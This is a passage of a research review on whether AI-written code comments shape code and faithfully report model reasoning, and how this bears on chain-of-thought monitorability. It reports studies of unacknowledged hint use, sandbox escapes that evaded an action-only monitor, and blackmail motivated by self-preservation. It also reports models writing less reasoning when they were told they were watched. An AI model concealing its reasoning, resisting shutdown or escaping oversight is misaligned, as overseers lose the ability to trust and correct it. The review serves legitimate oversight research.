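The exception was CLUTRR, the dataset about family relationships, where accuracy fell from 58.9% to 9.3%. Restoring a single introductory comment raised it to 39.6%, a gain of 30.3 points (the paper's text gives 31.3). In the math version, this comment introduces a Python program for answering the subquestions that follow and contains no information about the particular problem.

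Lyu and colleagues suggest that comments help most when a task needs outside knowledge or when the model has seen little of the programming language. The second condition applies to CLUTRR, where programs consist of lines like `relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son`, in a notation the researchers made up. The introductory line probably helped Codex recognize what kind of text came next. So a comment can have a large effect on a program without explaining why the program does what it does.

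### Do better programmers comment more?

These ablations used models that are long out of date. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide much more recent evidence in *Talking to Itself While Coding*. They first looked at how 88 models comment when solving competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They measured success by pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first program passes all tests.

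One study found no reliable link between the amount of commenting and success. Among the 16 models with a pass@1 of at least 80%, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 81.0% with comments making up 0.1% of its output tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5% with comments making up 71.4%. Most models also commented about as much on the problems they failed as on those they solved, although a few showed a moderate correlation between commenting and success.

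Comments could still matter a lot to some of these models. Many of the top scorers are reasoning models, and at least some of the token counts exclude the chain of thought. A model that wrote almost no comments may have planned in its chain of thought instead.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the content of the comments matters. They had a language model sort comments from 13 models into those that explain a choice, such as "Use dynamic programming because subproblems repeat", and those that only describe the code, such as "Sort the array". Stronger models explained their choices somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.61), but this was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-235B both scored about 60%, yet explanations made up 40.7% of GPT-5.4 Nano's comments and only 18.1% of Qwen3-235B's. The researchers found no robust link, but they note that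 one may still exist because 13 models is a small sample.

For a reviewer, this means that a program full of explanations is not much more likely to be correct than one without them.

### Borrowed comments

A survey can't separate cause from effect, so Pan and colleagues ran an intervention. Three strong models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast) solved each problem, starting with 5 to 15 lines of comments about their method. The researchers discarded the code and put the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if the weaker model had written them, then let it continue. They paired each strong model with four weaker ones, making 12 pairs.

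In one problem, comments from Gemini helped Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, correct its formula. Someone typing a word may have held down one key for too long, and the program has to count the words they might have meant. For example, "abbcccc" has runs of 1, 2 and 4 letters. The typist may have meant the word as it stands, or one with a shorter run of b's (1 possibility) or c's (3 possibilities), which makes 5. Qwen3-8B had multiplied the lengths of the runs, which would give 8. The correct method, given in Gemini's comments, is to subtract 1 from each run's length, add up the results and then add 1. With those comments, Qwen3-8B wrote that formula and passed. All 12 pairs went from failing this problem to passing it.

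The researchers then varied the borrowed text. The table shows the average change in the weaker model's score across the 12 pairs, compared with its score without borrowed text. It covers only problems the strong model had solved.

| Text placed before the code | Change in pass@1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Comments from a correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same comments with the lines shuffled | +11.7 |
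| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |
| Comments written for a different problem | −20.8 |

Correct comments raised scores in all 12 pairs, by 8.3 to 25.9 points. The extra text can't explain the gains, because random text of the same length lowered scores a lot. Comments about the wrong problem lowered them even more, which suggests that the models tried to follow them. Most of the harm was on easy problems, which the weaker models could often solve without help. Qwen3-8B's score on easy problems fell by 52.1 points when its answer began with Gemini's comments for a different problem.

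Competitive programming is a narrow test, so the researchers repeated the experiment with tasks from real Java and C# projects, using comments from Claude Opus 4.7. They compared correct and wrong-topic comments on the tasks Claude had solved. In Java, models passed only with the correct comments in 75 cases and only with the wrong-topic ones in 9. In C#, the counts were 20 and 2. Most results for individual models were too small to be significant, but the overall direction was the same.

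### One wrong step

Comments from failed solutions did not reliably raise or lower the weaker models' scores. Pan and colleagues point out a confound, so this result doesn't show that wrong comments are harmless. The strong models failed the hardest problems, and the weaker models could solve hardly any of these anyway, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The comments on failed solutions may also have been more tentative.

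To get around this, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replace the main method or one key step in correct comments with a wrong one, keeping the length and confident tone. This changed an average of 2.3 of about 10 lines, and the researchers checked 50 of the altered blocks by hand.

Without borrowed comments, Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the 757 problems that Gemini had solved, or about 406. With correct comments it solved 70.8%, or about 536, and with corrupted comments 48.2%, or about 365. Changing roughly two lines in ten therefore reduced the number it solved by about 171, leaving it about 41 below its total without borrowed comments. The other three models also lost nearly all of their gains, scoring within 3 points of their results without borrowed comments.

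This is the study's best evidence that the content of a comment matters, because the problems, the format and most of the words stayed the same. It also shows that a reviewer who skims the comments could easily miss the one false step that ruins the program, since Gemini was told to write comments that a competent programmer might have written.

An accurate comment can also cause a bug. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) describes a Java program that the model CodeLlama translated correctly into C++. After another model added comments containing the word "grid", CodeLlama treated the word as a variable name, so its new translation used an undeclared variable called `grid`.

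Comments seem to influence models more than some other kinds of text do. Lam and colleagues had models predict the output of programs after adding false comments or print statements that display false messages when the program runs. On one set of problems, the accuracy of o3-mini at its low reasoning setting fell 12.3 points with the comments and 3.6 with the print statements. Accuracy also tended to fall further as the researchers added false comments to more of the program.

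This influence could help with oversight. If an agent wrote its comments first and then paused, a manager who knew no Python could correct "more than 10 days" before the model wrote the loop. Lyu and colleagues suggest that comments could let people without programming skills debug a model, though they did not test this. Correcting comments would not have fixed the refund program, because its comment already gave the rule the manager had asked for and the model still wrote code that did something else.

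### Hints or a derivation?

Correct comment blocks kept 68% of their benefit for the weaker models when the lines were shuffled into random order. If the models had followed the comments as a chain of reasoning, in which each line prepares the next, shuffling should have removed the benefit. Pan and colleagues conclude that the lines work mostly as separate hints, and that a smaller part of the benefit depends on their order.

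In the typing problem, for example, the line with the formula would be nearly enough by itself, wherever it appeared. But the steps in that block were numbered, so a model might recover the original order of some shuffled blocks. This makes the result slightly weaker evidence against step-by-step reasoning.

Some hints must matter more than others, because changing about a quarter of the lines removed all of the benefit. The likely reason is that the researchers had deliberately changed the most important step. Unlike a missing hint, which leaves the model to work something out for itself, a false hint can mislead it.

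The researchers also rewrote correct comments in four ways for two of the models. Paraphrasing them made little difference. Shortening them lowered one model's score by 2.7 points and raised the other's by 3.4. Replacing specific details with vague descriptions lowered scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points, even though nothing in the comments was false.

Adding hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" to the comments did not significantly change how much these models relied on them. A human reader would probably take "maybe" as a sign that a line needed checking.

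### Telling a model to comment, or not to

Borrowed comments give a weak model information it may not have. An agent that comments its own plan gets no such help, so for code plans it matters more whether a model's own comments affect the code it writes. Pan and colleagues tested this by adding nine different instructions about comments to the prompts of 14 models. The table gives pass@1 for six of the models under three of the instructions.

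| Model | No instruction (%) | No comments allowed (%) | Detailed comments required (%) | Comments must give reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.5 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.1 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 64.6 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 59.6 | 46.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.7 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0 | 35.4 | 41.3 | 40.1 |

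Forbidding comments hurt Gemma, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most. All three normally comment heavily, with comments making up 58.6% of Gemma's output. Pan and colleagues infer that these models depend on the comments they write before the code. This is the most direct evidence that a model's own comments can affect its code, although the instruction not to comment may have changed other things too. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher without comments, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether that rise is significant.

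The effect of requiring comments varied widely between models. Requiring detailed comments raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 5.8 points and lowered Gemma's by 11.5. Asking for a block of comments at the top of the program, in the format the strong models had used, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 13.7. The models generally wrote the kind of comments requested, so failure to follow the instructions doesn't explain the differences. A company that requires its agents to comment every step would need to test whether this makes their code worse.

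No instruction helped nearly as much as borrowed comments did. Of the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly, gaining 4.4 points when told to write detailed comments. Pan and colleagues compare this with the 18.1 points it gained on average from correct borrowed comments, and conclude that the instruction recovered about 24% of the benefit. But they measured the 18.1-point gain only on problems the strong models had solved, and the 4.4-point gain on the whole benchmark. Qwen3-8B gained about 15 points from borrowed comments on the whole benchmark, so the instruction recovered closer to 29% of the benefit.

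More elaborate planning didn't help much either. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B to write a structured plan in comments before the code. In another test, they had each model write a separate plan, then gave it back to the model. The four changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was significant. Gemini's comments had helped weaker models a lot, but a longer plan added little for Gemini itself.

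A model may also keep following a plan that is no longer in its text. *From Plan to Action* (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs, some of which had instructions to follow a standard sequence of phases. Agents without those instructions still went through many of the same phases. Leaving one phase out of the instructions did more harm than giving no plan at all. So even if removing a comment doesn't change the code, the idea behind the comment may still have influenced the code.

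### Reasoning in the middle of a line

Comments can only interrupt a program at certain points. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to stop and reason anywhere in its code, even partway through a line. The model wrote these thoughts between special markers, and software removed them before running the program. The model also reasoned before it began the code.

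The method helped only after training. When the researchers just prompted the model to reason this way, its average score on four programming benchmarks fell from 61.0% to 56.9%. After training, it scored 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for a version trained to reason only before the code. On LeetCode, one of the four benchmarks, a variant that put its reasoning between lines of code, much like comments, scored 67.2%, compared with 69.4% for the full method.

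The researchers then replaced the words of each thought inside the code with meaningless padding and let the model continue. Its LeetCode score fell only from 69.4% to 67.6%, still far above the 50.6% it scored before training. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take the drop as evidence that the thoughts are valuable, but most of the improvement remained without them. The researchers suggest that the model can still do some reasoning internally while it processes the padding. The reasoning before the code was also left intact, and may have included most of what the model needed.

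This looks different from Pan and colleagues' experiment, where random text did serious damage. But their models had not been trained with such text, and it came at the start of the answer, where a plan would normally be. Together, the two results suggest that how much the words matter depends on the model's training and on where else it can reason.

Jiang and colleagues also say their method makes the model's decisions more transparent, because the model tends to pause where it is uncertain about the next tokens. A reviewer could use those pauses to decide which lines to check first. But the version they used for most tests often paused at stereotyped places, such as right after an equals sign, so a pause isn't always a sign of difficulty. The reviewer would also need a saved copy of the model's thoughts, because the finished program doesn't include them.

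### Influence and explanation

This evidence shows that code can depend on the comments before it, but not that the comments give the model's reasons. The comment about skipping Acme's orders may well have caused the loop below it. But the agent may have written that comment because an example program in its prompt skipped Acme's orders, and then added a sensible reason. The comment would then have influenced the code but misstated why the agent skipped the orders.

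In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found something very similar in ordinary chains of thought. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

Next, they removed the hint from the question and gave the model the opening sentences of that chain of thought to continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. With the hint gone, the text was clearly influencing the answer. Yet the text didn't mention the professor, whose hint had originally swayed the reasoning toward that answer.

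A stated reason can also have almost no influence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models often resorted to blackmail. Some wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers had the models repeatedly rewrite their reasoning from that point until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. This hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The sentences about self-preservation seem to have been closer to a rationalization than to the motive a reader would naturally take them for.

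The rewriting was necessary because models often repeat an idea after someone deletes it. The same could happen with code. If a researcher deleted a comment about the 10-day limit, the model might repeat the limit in a later comment or a variable name, which would make the original comment seem less important than it was.

Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of inserted text depends on who wrote it. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Those written by people or taken from other models had small and unstable effects, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects.

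The comments behind the 17.2-point figure came from other models, so it measures how much a correct solution from outside helps a weaker model. An agent's own comments could matter more or less than that. Pan and colleagues accept this, describing the borrowed comments as a measuring instrument and not a model of how comments naturally work.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the comments in an agent's own plan. For the refund program, researchers could stop the model just before the comment and have it write the comment and the loop 100 times. They could then count how often `>` appears below "more than 10 days" and below "at least 10 days".

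The comment and the code might still agree only because both followed the wording of the manager's request. To check this, the researchers could put the same comment under a request with a different limit and see which limit the code used. If it used the comment's limit, that would show that the comment had influenced the code. To learn what had led the model to write the comment, they would still need evidence from inside the model.

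## Do the comments report what the model computed?

A reviewer can run a program to check whether a comment describes it correctly, and a researcher can change the comment to see whether the code changes too. Neither method shows whether the comment reports how the model arrived at the code. That computation takes place in the model's activations, which are numbers the network calculates for each token at each layer and which don't appear in the comment or the code.

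*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem as finding a function that reads a question and a model's chain of thought, then returns 1 if the chain of thought misrepresents the model's internal reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can observe the internal reasoning, so the function's output can't be checked directly. As a substitute, two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought, looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps or an argument that seemed to work backward from its conclusion. They judged 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a correct answer to be unfaithful.

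The experts' close agreement shows only that they recognized the same signs in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but that isn't how it computed the sum. An expert using these criteria would probably still have called the explanation faithful, because it had no gaps or contradictions.

No published study seems to have compared the comments in a program with the activations of the model that wrote them. Most of the better evidence comes from experiments on chains of thought in prose. These are a reasonable place to start, because the same network writes both prose and comments, one token at a time.

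### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can settle on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a large Anthropic model of the time for this. The model answered multiple-choice questions after writing a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long. The researchers then had it answer with none of the chain, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four had probably made no difference.

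They also added mistakes to the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. Another model then changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, and the first model continued from there. It got 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still gave the correct figure, so the model was evidently relying on the text it appeared to have written.

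The table covers five of the eight tests. A score of 0 in the last two columns would mean that the change never affected the answer.

| Test | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
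| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three easiest tests. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied most on the reasoning in tests where it did badly without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

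Two more tests checked whether the model used the text in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra tokens alone were not helping. Paraphrasing the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in the exact wording. The result with dots may not hold for newer models. Jiang and colleagues' small coding model, which was trained to reason partway through a line of code, kept most of its improvement when padding replaced that reasoning.

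Lanham and colleagues also concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks. For that comparison they used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that a weak model may repeat its answer simply because it favors one letter. They adjusted for this by shuffling the options:

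adjusted unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

For a model that always picks A, both shares are 1, so it scores 1. A model that answers every question correctly also has 1 in the numerator. But if each question has four options, a random shuffle leaves the right answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so this model scores 1/0.25 = 4. It looks four times as unfaithful as the model that always picks A, regardless of what either model wrote.

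Real models showed a similar pattern. Across three families of open models, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the adjusted score and 2.5% in the original. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy reveals much about faithfulness. But they found that the larger Llama 2 models relied less on their written reasoning by both scores, so the trend may be real.

A capable model may have learned to do internally the same steps it writes down. Deleting the text would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the text described the computation accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has reached its answer can be faithful.

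If the model writes the same refund loop without the comment "Refund shipping on orders more than 10 days late", the comment wasn't necessary for writing the loop, but it could still be a fair account of how the model understood the task.

### Planting a hint

Researchers have no record of what caused a model's answer to check its explanation against, but they can add a cause themselves, as Macar and colleagues did with the professor's hint. If a model switches to a wrong option when they add a hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

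Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave a similar test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only rearranged the options and rarely changed an answer. These are the results for the other five:

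| What the prompt told the model | Answers that switched | Switches where the model acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| A tag on the question lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4 |

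Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, leaving 3,115 switched answers with no acknowledgment. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about an answer they had supposedly given before, which is a concern for agents because they constantly build on their own earlier output.

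These rates depend a lot on how researchers run and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Young also used two scoring methods. In the main one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to other models. For the professor hint, the main method gave 53.9% and the other gave 97.3%. Most of the models evidently mentioned the professor, but many did so without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

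Training can make models even less likely to acknowledge hints. Young reports that in a study by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, taught models to exploit hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent may therefore be least likely to mention influences that seem innocent, such as a sample program in its prompt.

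It is unclear whether a comment is more like a chain of thought or a final answer. A reasoning model usually thinks in prose before it writes the program, so its comments are part of what it delivers. Young used a simple keyword search to count mentions of the hint separately in chains of thought and final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

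Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognized. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. But comments are also short, and programs in the training data rarely contain comments about what the programmer had been told. A reviewer who can read only the finished program probably learns less about such influences than one who can also read the chain of thought.

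Researchers could easily design a hint test for comments. They could ask an agent to write the refund program 100 times with a prompt whose example skips orders shipped by Acme, and 100 times with a prompt whose example doesn't. If the first set of programs skipped Acme's orders far more often, the example would be the cause. Researchers could then count how many comments mentioned the example and how many gave another reason, such as Acme's own compensation scheme.

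Even a perfect score would show only that the model's comments mention the cause the researchers planted. A model could write in its comments that it copied the example and still misdescribe how it chose between `>` and `>=`.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this limitation by examining the model's activations. The researchers identified activation patterns that correspond to ideas, such as "a number ending in 6", and traced how some patterns contribute to others and eventually to the output.

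The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path computed the last digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The other path roughly estimated the total. If that estimate was between 88 and 97, for example, the two results together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get the tens digit, 9. The model instead gets the tens digit from its estimate, and none of its steps corresponds to carrying.

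Both methods give the right answer here, but someone who believed the model's explanation would look for the wrong cause when it made a mistake. If the model answered 85, they would suspect a forgotten carry, when the actual cause might be a bad estimate. An agent's comment could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The reviewer might trust a rule because its stated reason is good, then find that the agent drops the rule in a case where the reason still applies.

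The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition in its own way. This is plausible, and it would apply at least as well to comments, since human programmers wrote many of the comments that models learn from. Training on them teaches a model what a programmer would say about a line of code, which may not match how the model produced that line.

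A comment that comes before the code may not describe a fresh decision, because other results from the same study suggest that a model can plan a word well before writing it. In one example, the model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit" before it started the line. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted the pattern for "green", it ended in "green". These interventions are stronger evidence than finding the pattern alone, because a network can represent something without using it.

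If models plan code in a similar way, an agent could settle on the structure of a loop before it writes the comment describing it. The comment might describe the loop very well, but the fact that it comes before the code wouldn't show whether the model used it to work out the code.

In another case, the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily compute. It sometimes described a calculation that they found no sign of in its activations. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backward from that answer to find steps that led to it. For example, if a user suggests that 5 times some cosine is 4, the model only has to write that the cosine is 0.8, and the multiplication will be correct. Working backward like this is the clearest evidence that steps can be written to justify a result the model already had.

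These cases come from short prompts to a small 2024 model. They show that written explanations can be wrong about the process behind them, but not how often this happens.

To apply the method to the refund program, researchers would have to find the model's patterns for "more than 10" and "at least 10" and see which was active when it wrote the comment and when it wrote the symbol. If "at least 10" was active both times, the comment would not match the rule the model was using. If "at least 10" became active only when the model wrote the symbol, the comment would have been accurate when written, and the model would have made the mistake afterward.

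### Harder problems without writing

Models can now do much more without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

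One AISI test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without written working. According to *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring Too?* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability largely to how well a model predicts text. The usual measure of that is perplexity:

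perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave each one a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also help.

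This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on written reasoning, because a language model's initial training consists of raising those same log-probabilities. Ordinary progress in training therefore reduces how much reasoning a model has to write down. draganover (2026) reaches the same conclusion in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in their models. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down.

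Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models were bad at this, in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, according to ifeng, AISI had found that recent models were more reliable than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

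Length doesn't protect a reader of comments in the same way, because a ten-word comment is easy for a model to control. The models in Pan and colleagues' study generally wrote whatever kind of comments the prompt requested. Models also write comments for a reader. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Models are unlikely to treat comments as more private than their reasoning.

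A monitor that sees only an agent's actions, and not its explanations, can miss misbehavior. AISI tested such a monitor on agents that were trying to escape from a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

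Written reasoning is therefore still useful for oversight even when it isn't fully faithful. Developers call this usefulness "monitorability", a more modest property than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it is cheating. A chain of thought that omits half of the model's reasons can still reveal that the model is cheating.

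*Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 study behind that post, found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. It suggests replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which can be similarly capable and give monitors more text to check, but uses more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning as it answered also helped. Comments might be useful in the same limited way, but the study did not test them separately.

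### When the model has to write

The best reply to this evidence is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out steps. On those tasks, the text has to contain part of the computation, and a monitor can read it.

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that each pass through the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps, a limit that researchers call its depth. On a hard problem, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as part of the input for the next pass. For example, a network with 100 layers that can each do one step would need three passes for a calculation with 300 sequential steps, so it would have to write down something useful at least twice. Rows of dots wouldn't help, because they carry no result from one pass to the next.

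This fits Lanham and colleagues' results, in which the model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions.

A developer could weaken the argument by making models deeper. In September 2026, news reports suggested that OpenAI had been testing a design for Astra that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Responds to the "Opaque Reasoning" Controversy* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet IT Home, Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's best models, including Astra, is less than twice that of GPT-4. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architectural changes, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding about perplexity. Depth is still limited, but models now do far more within that limit.

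In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that this kind of monitoring might be fragile and recommended using it alongside other methods. AISI takes a similar view, and expects monitoring to work best where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

Very few comments in a code plan would meet this condition. The refund loop has one condition and one payment, and any current model could write it without a comment. For the argument to apply, the comments would need to contain intermediate results that the model couldn't work out otherwise. Suppose the shop promised delivery within five working days on everything ordered on Friday, December 18, and the model works out the cutoff for refunds as it writes:

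```python
# Ordered Fri 18 Dec, promised within 5 working days
# 21, 22, 23 and 24 Dec make 4; 25 and 28 Dec are holidays
# Due Tue 29 Dec, so more than 10 days late means after 8 Jan
if order.delivered > date(2027, 1, 8):
    refund(order.id, order.shipping)
```

These comments do show intermediate steps. A researcher could test whether the model used them by removing December 28 from the list of holidays and letting the model continue from the third line. If it then gave the due date as December 28 and the cutoff as January 7, it was calculating from the comment. If it still wrote January 8, it got the answer from somewhere else.

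In practice, a leading model would probably not get the answer from its comments. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning is unlikely to need three lines of notes to count working days. If the task did require written reasoning, a reasoning model would normally do it in its chain of thought before starting the program. The comments would then copy or summarize that work, and the model could change or omit them without affecting the result. The argument that a model needs its comments applies most strongly when the model writes its program with no separate reasoning first, on a problem near the limit of its ability.

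The model could also have Python count the days, using a list of holidays and a short loop. This is usually better for a reviewer, because the interpreter would do the calculation exactly as written and the execution trace could record the due date. But the comments would then contain even less of the computation.

Even a difficult task only forces a model to write down what it needs for the next step. The model may need December 29 to find the cutoff, but it doesn't need to record why it chose a fixed date over a general rule, or why it counted from the day after the order. It could write all three lines of working correctly, depend on each one, and never mention that it had copied the approach from an example in its prompt.

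## Do comments help reviewers find errors?

Even if a comment is wrong about how the model arrived at its code, it can still help a reviewer notice that the code is wrong. Only an experiment on readers can show whether comments do help. Nobody seems to have run the obvious one yet, in which people would review an agent's plans with and without the comments. In the closest studies, people judged assertions, data analyses and short programs.

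### Programmers and wrong assertions

Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions, such as the shop's check that a refund never exceeds the shipping charge, instead of a whole program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell good assertions from bad ones. Each of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw ten short functions. Every function came with a description of what it should do and an assertion that an OpenAI model had written about its result. Most also had a comment explaining the assertion. Participants were told to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct.

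Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion kept each element of the first list that was also in the second, but it didn't remove repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion computes [1, 1] and reports an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it. For the same function, 92% accepted the correct assertion.

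Review at this level removes few mistakes. If 10 out of 100 assertions were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would accept about 5 of the wrong ones and 67 of the right ones, and reject the other 23 right ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

Before the study, the researchers registered a prediction that comments would help. They prepared four comments for every assertion. One matched it exactly, one added a condition, one left a condition out, and one did both. Comments did not make people significantly more accurate, even when the comments matched the assertion exactly. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact comment than on one with no comment.

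An accurate comment on a wrong assertion may not help because it describes the same wrong rule, and the reader still has to notice that the function needs a different one. Everyone in the study, including people who saw no comment, could also read an English description of the function, so the study measured only what a comment adds to that description. Comments might help more when people have only the code.

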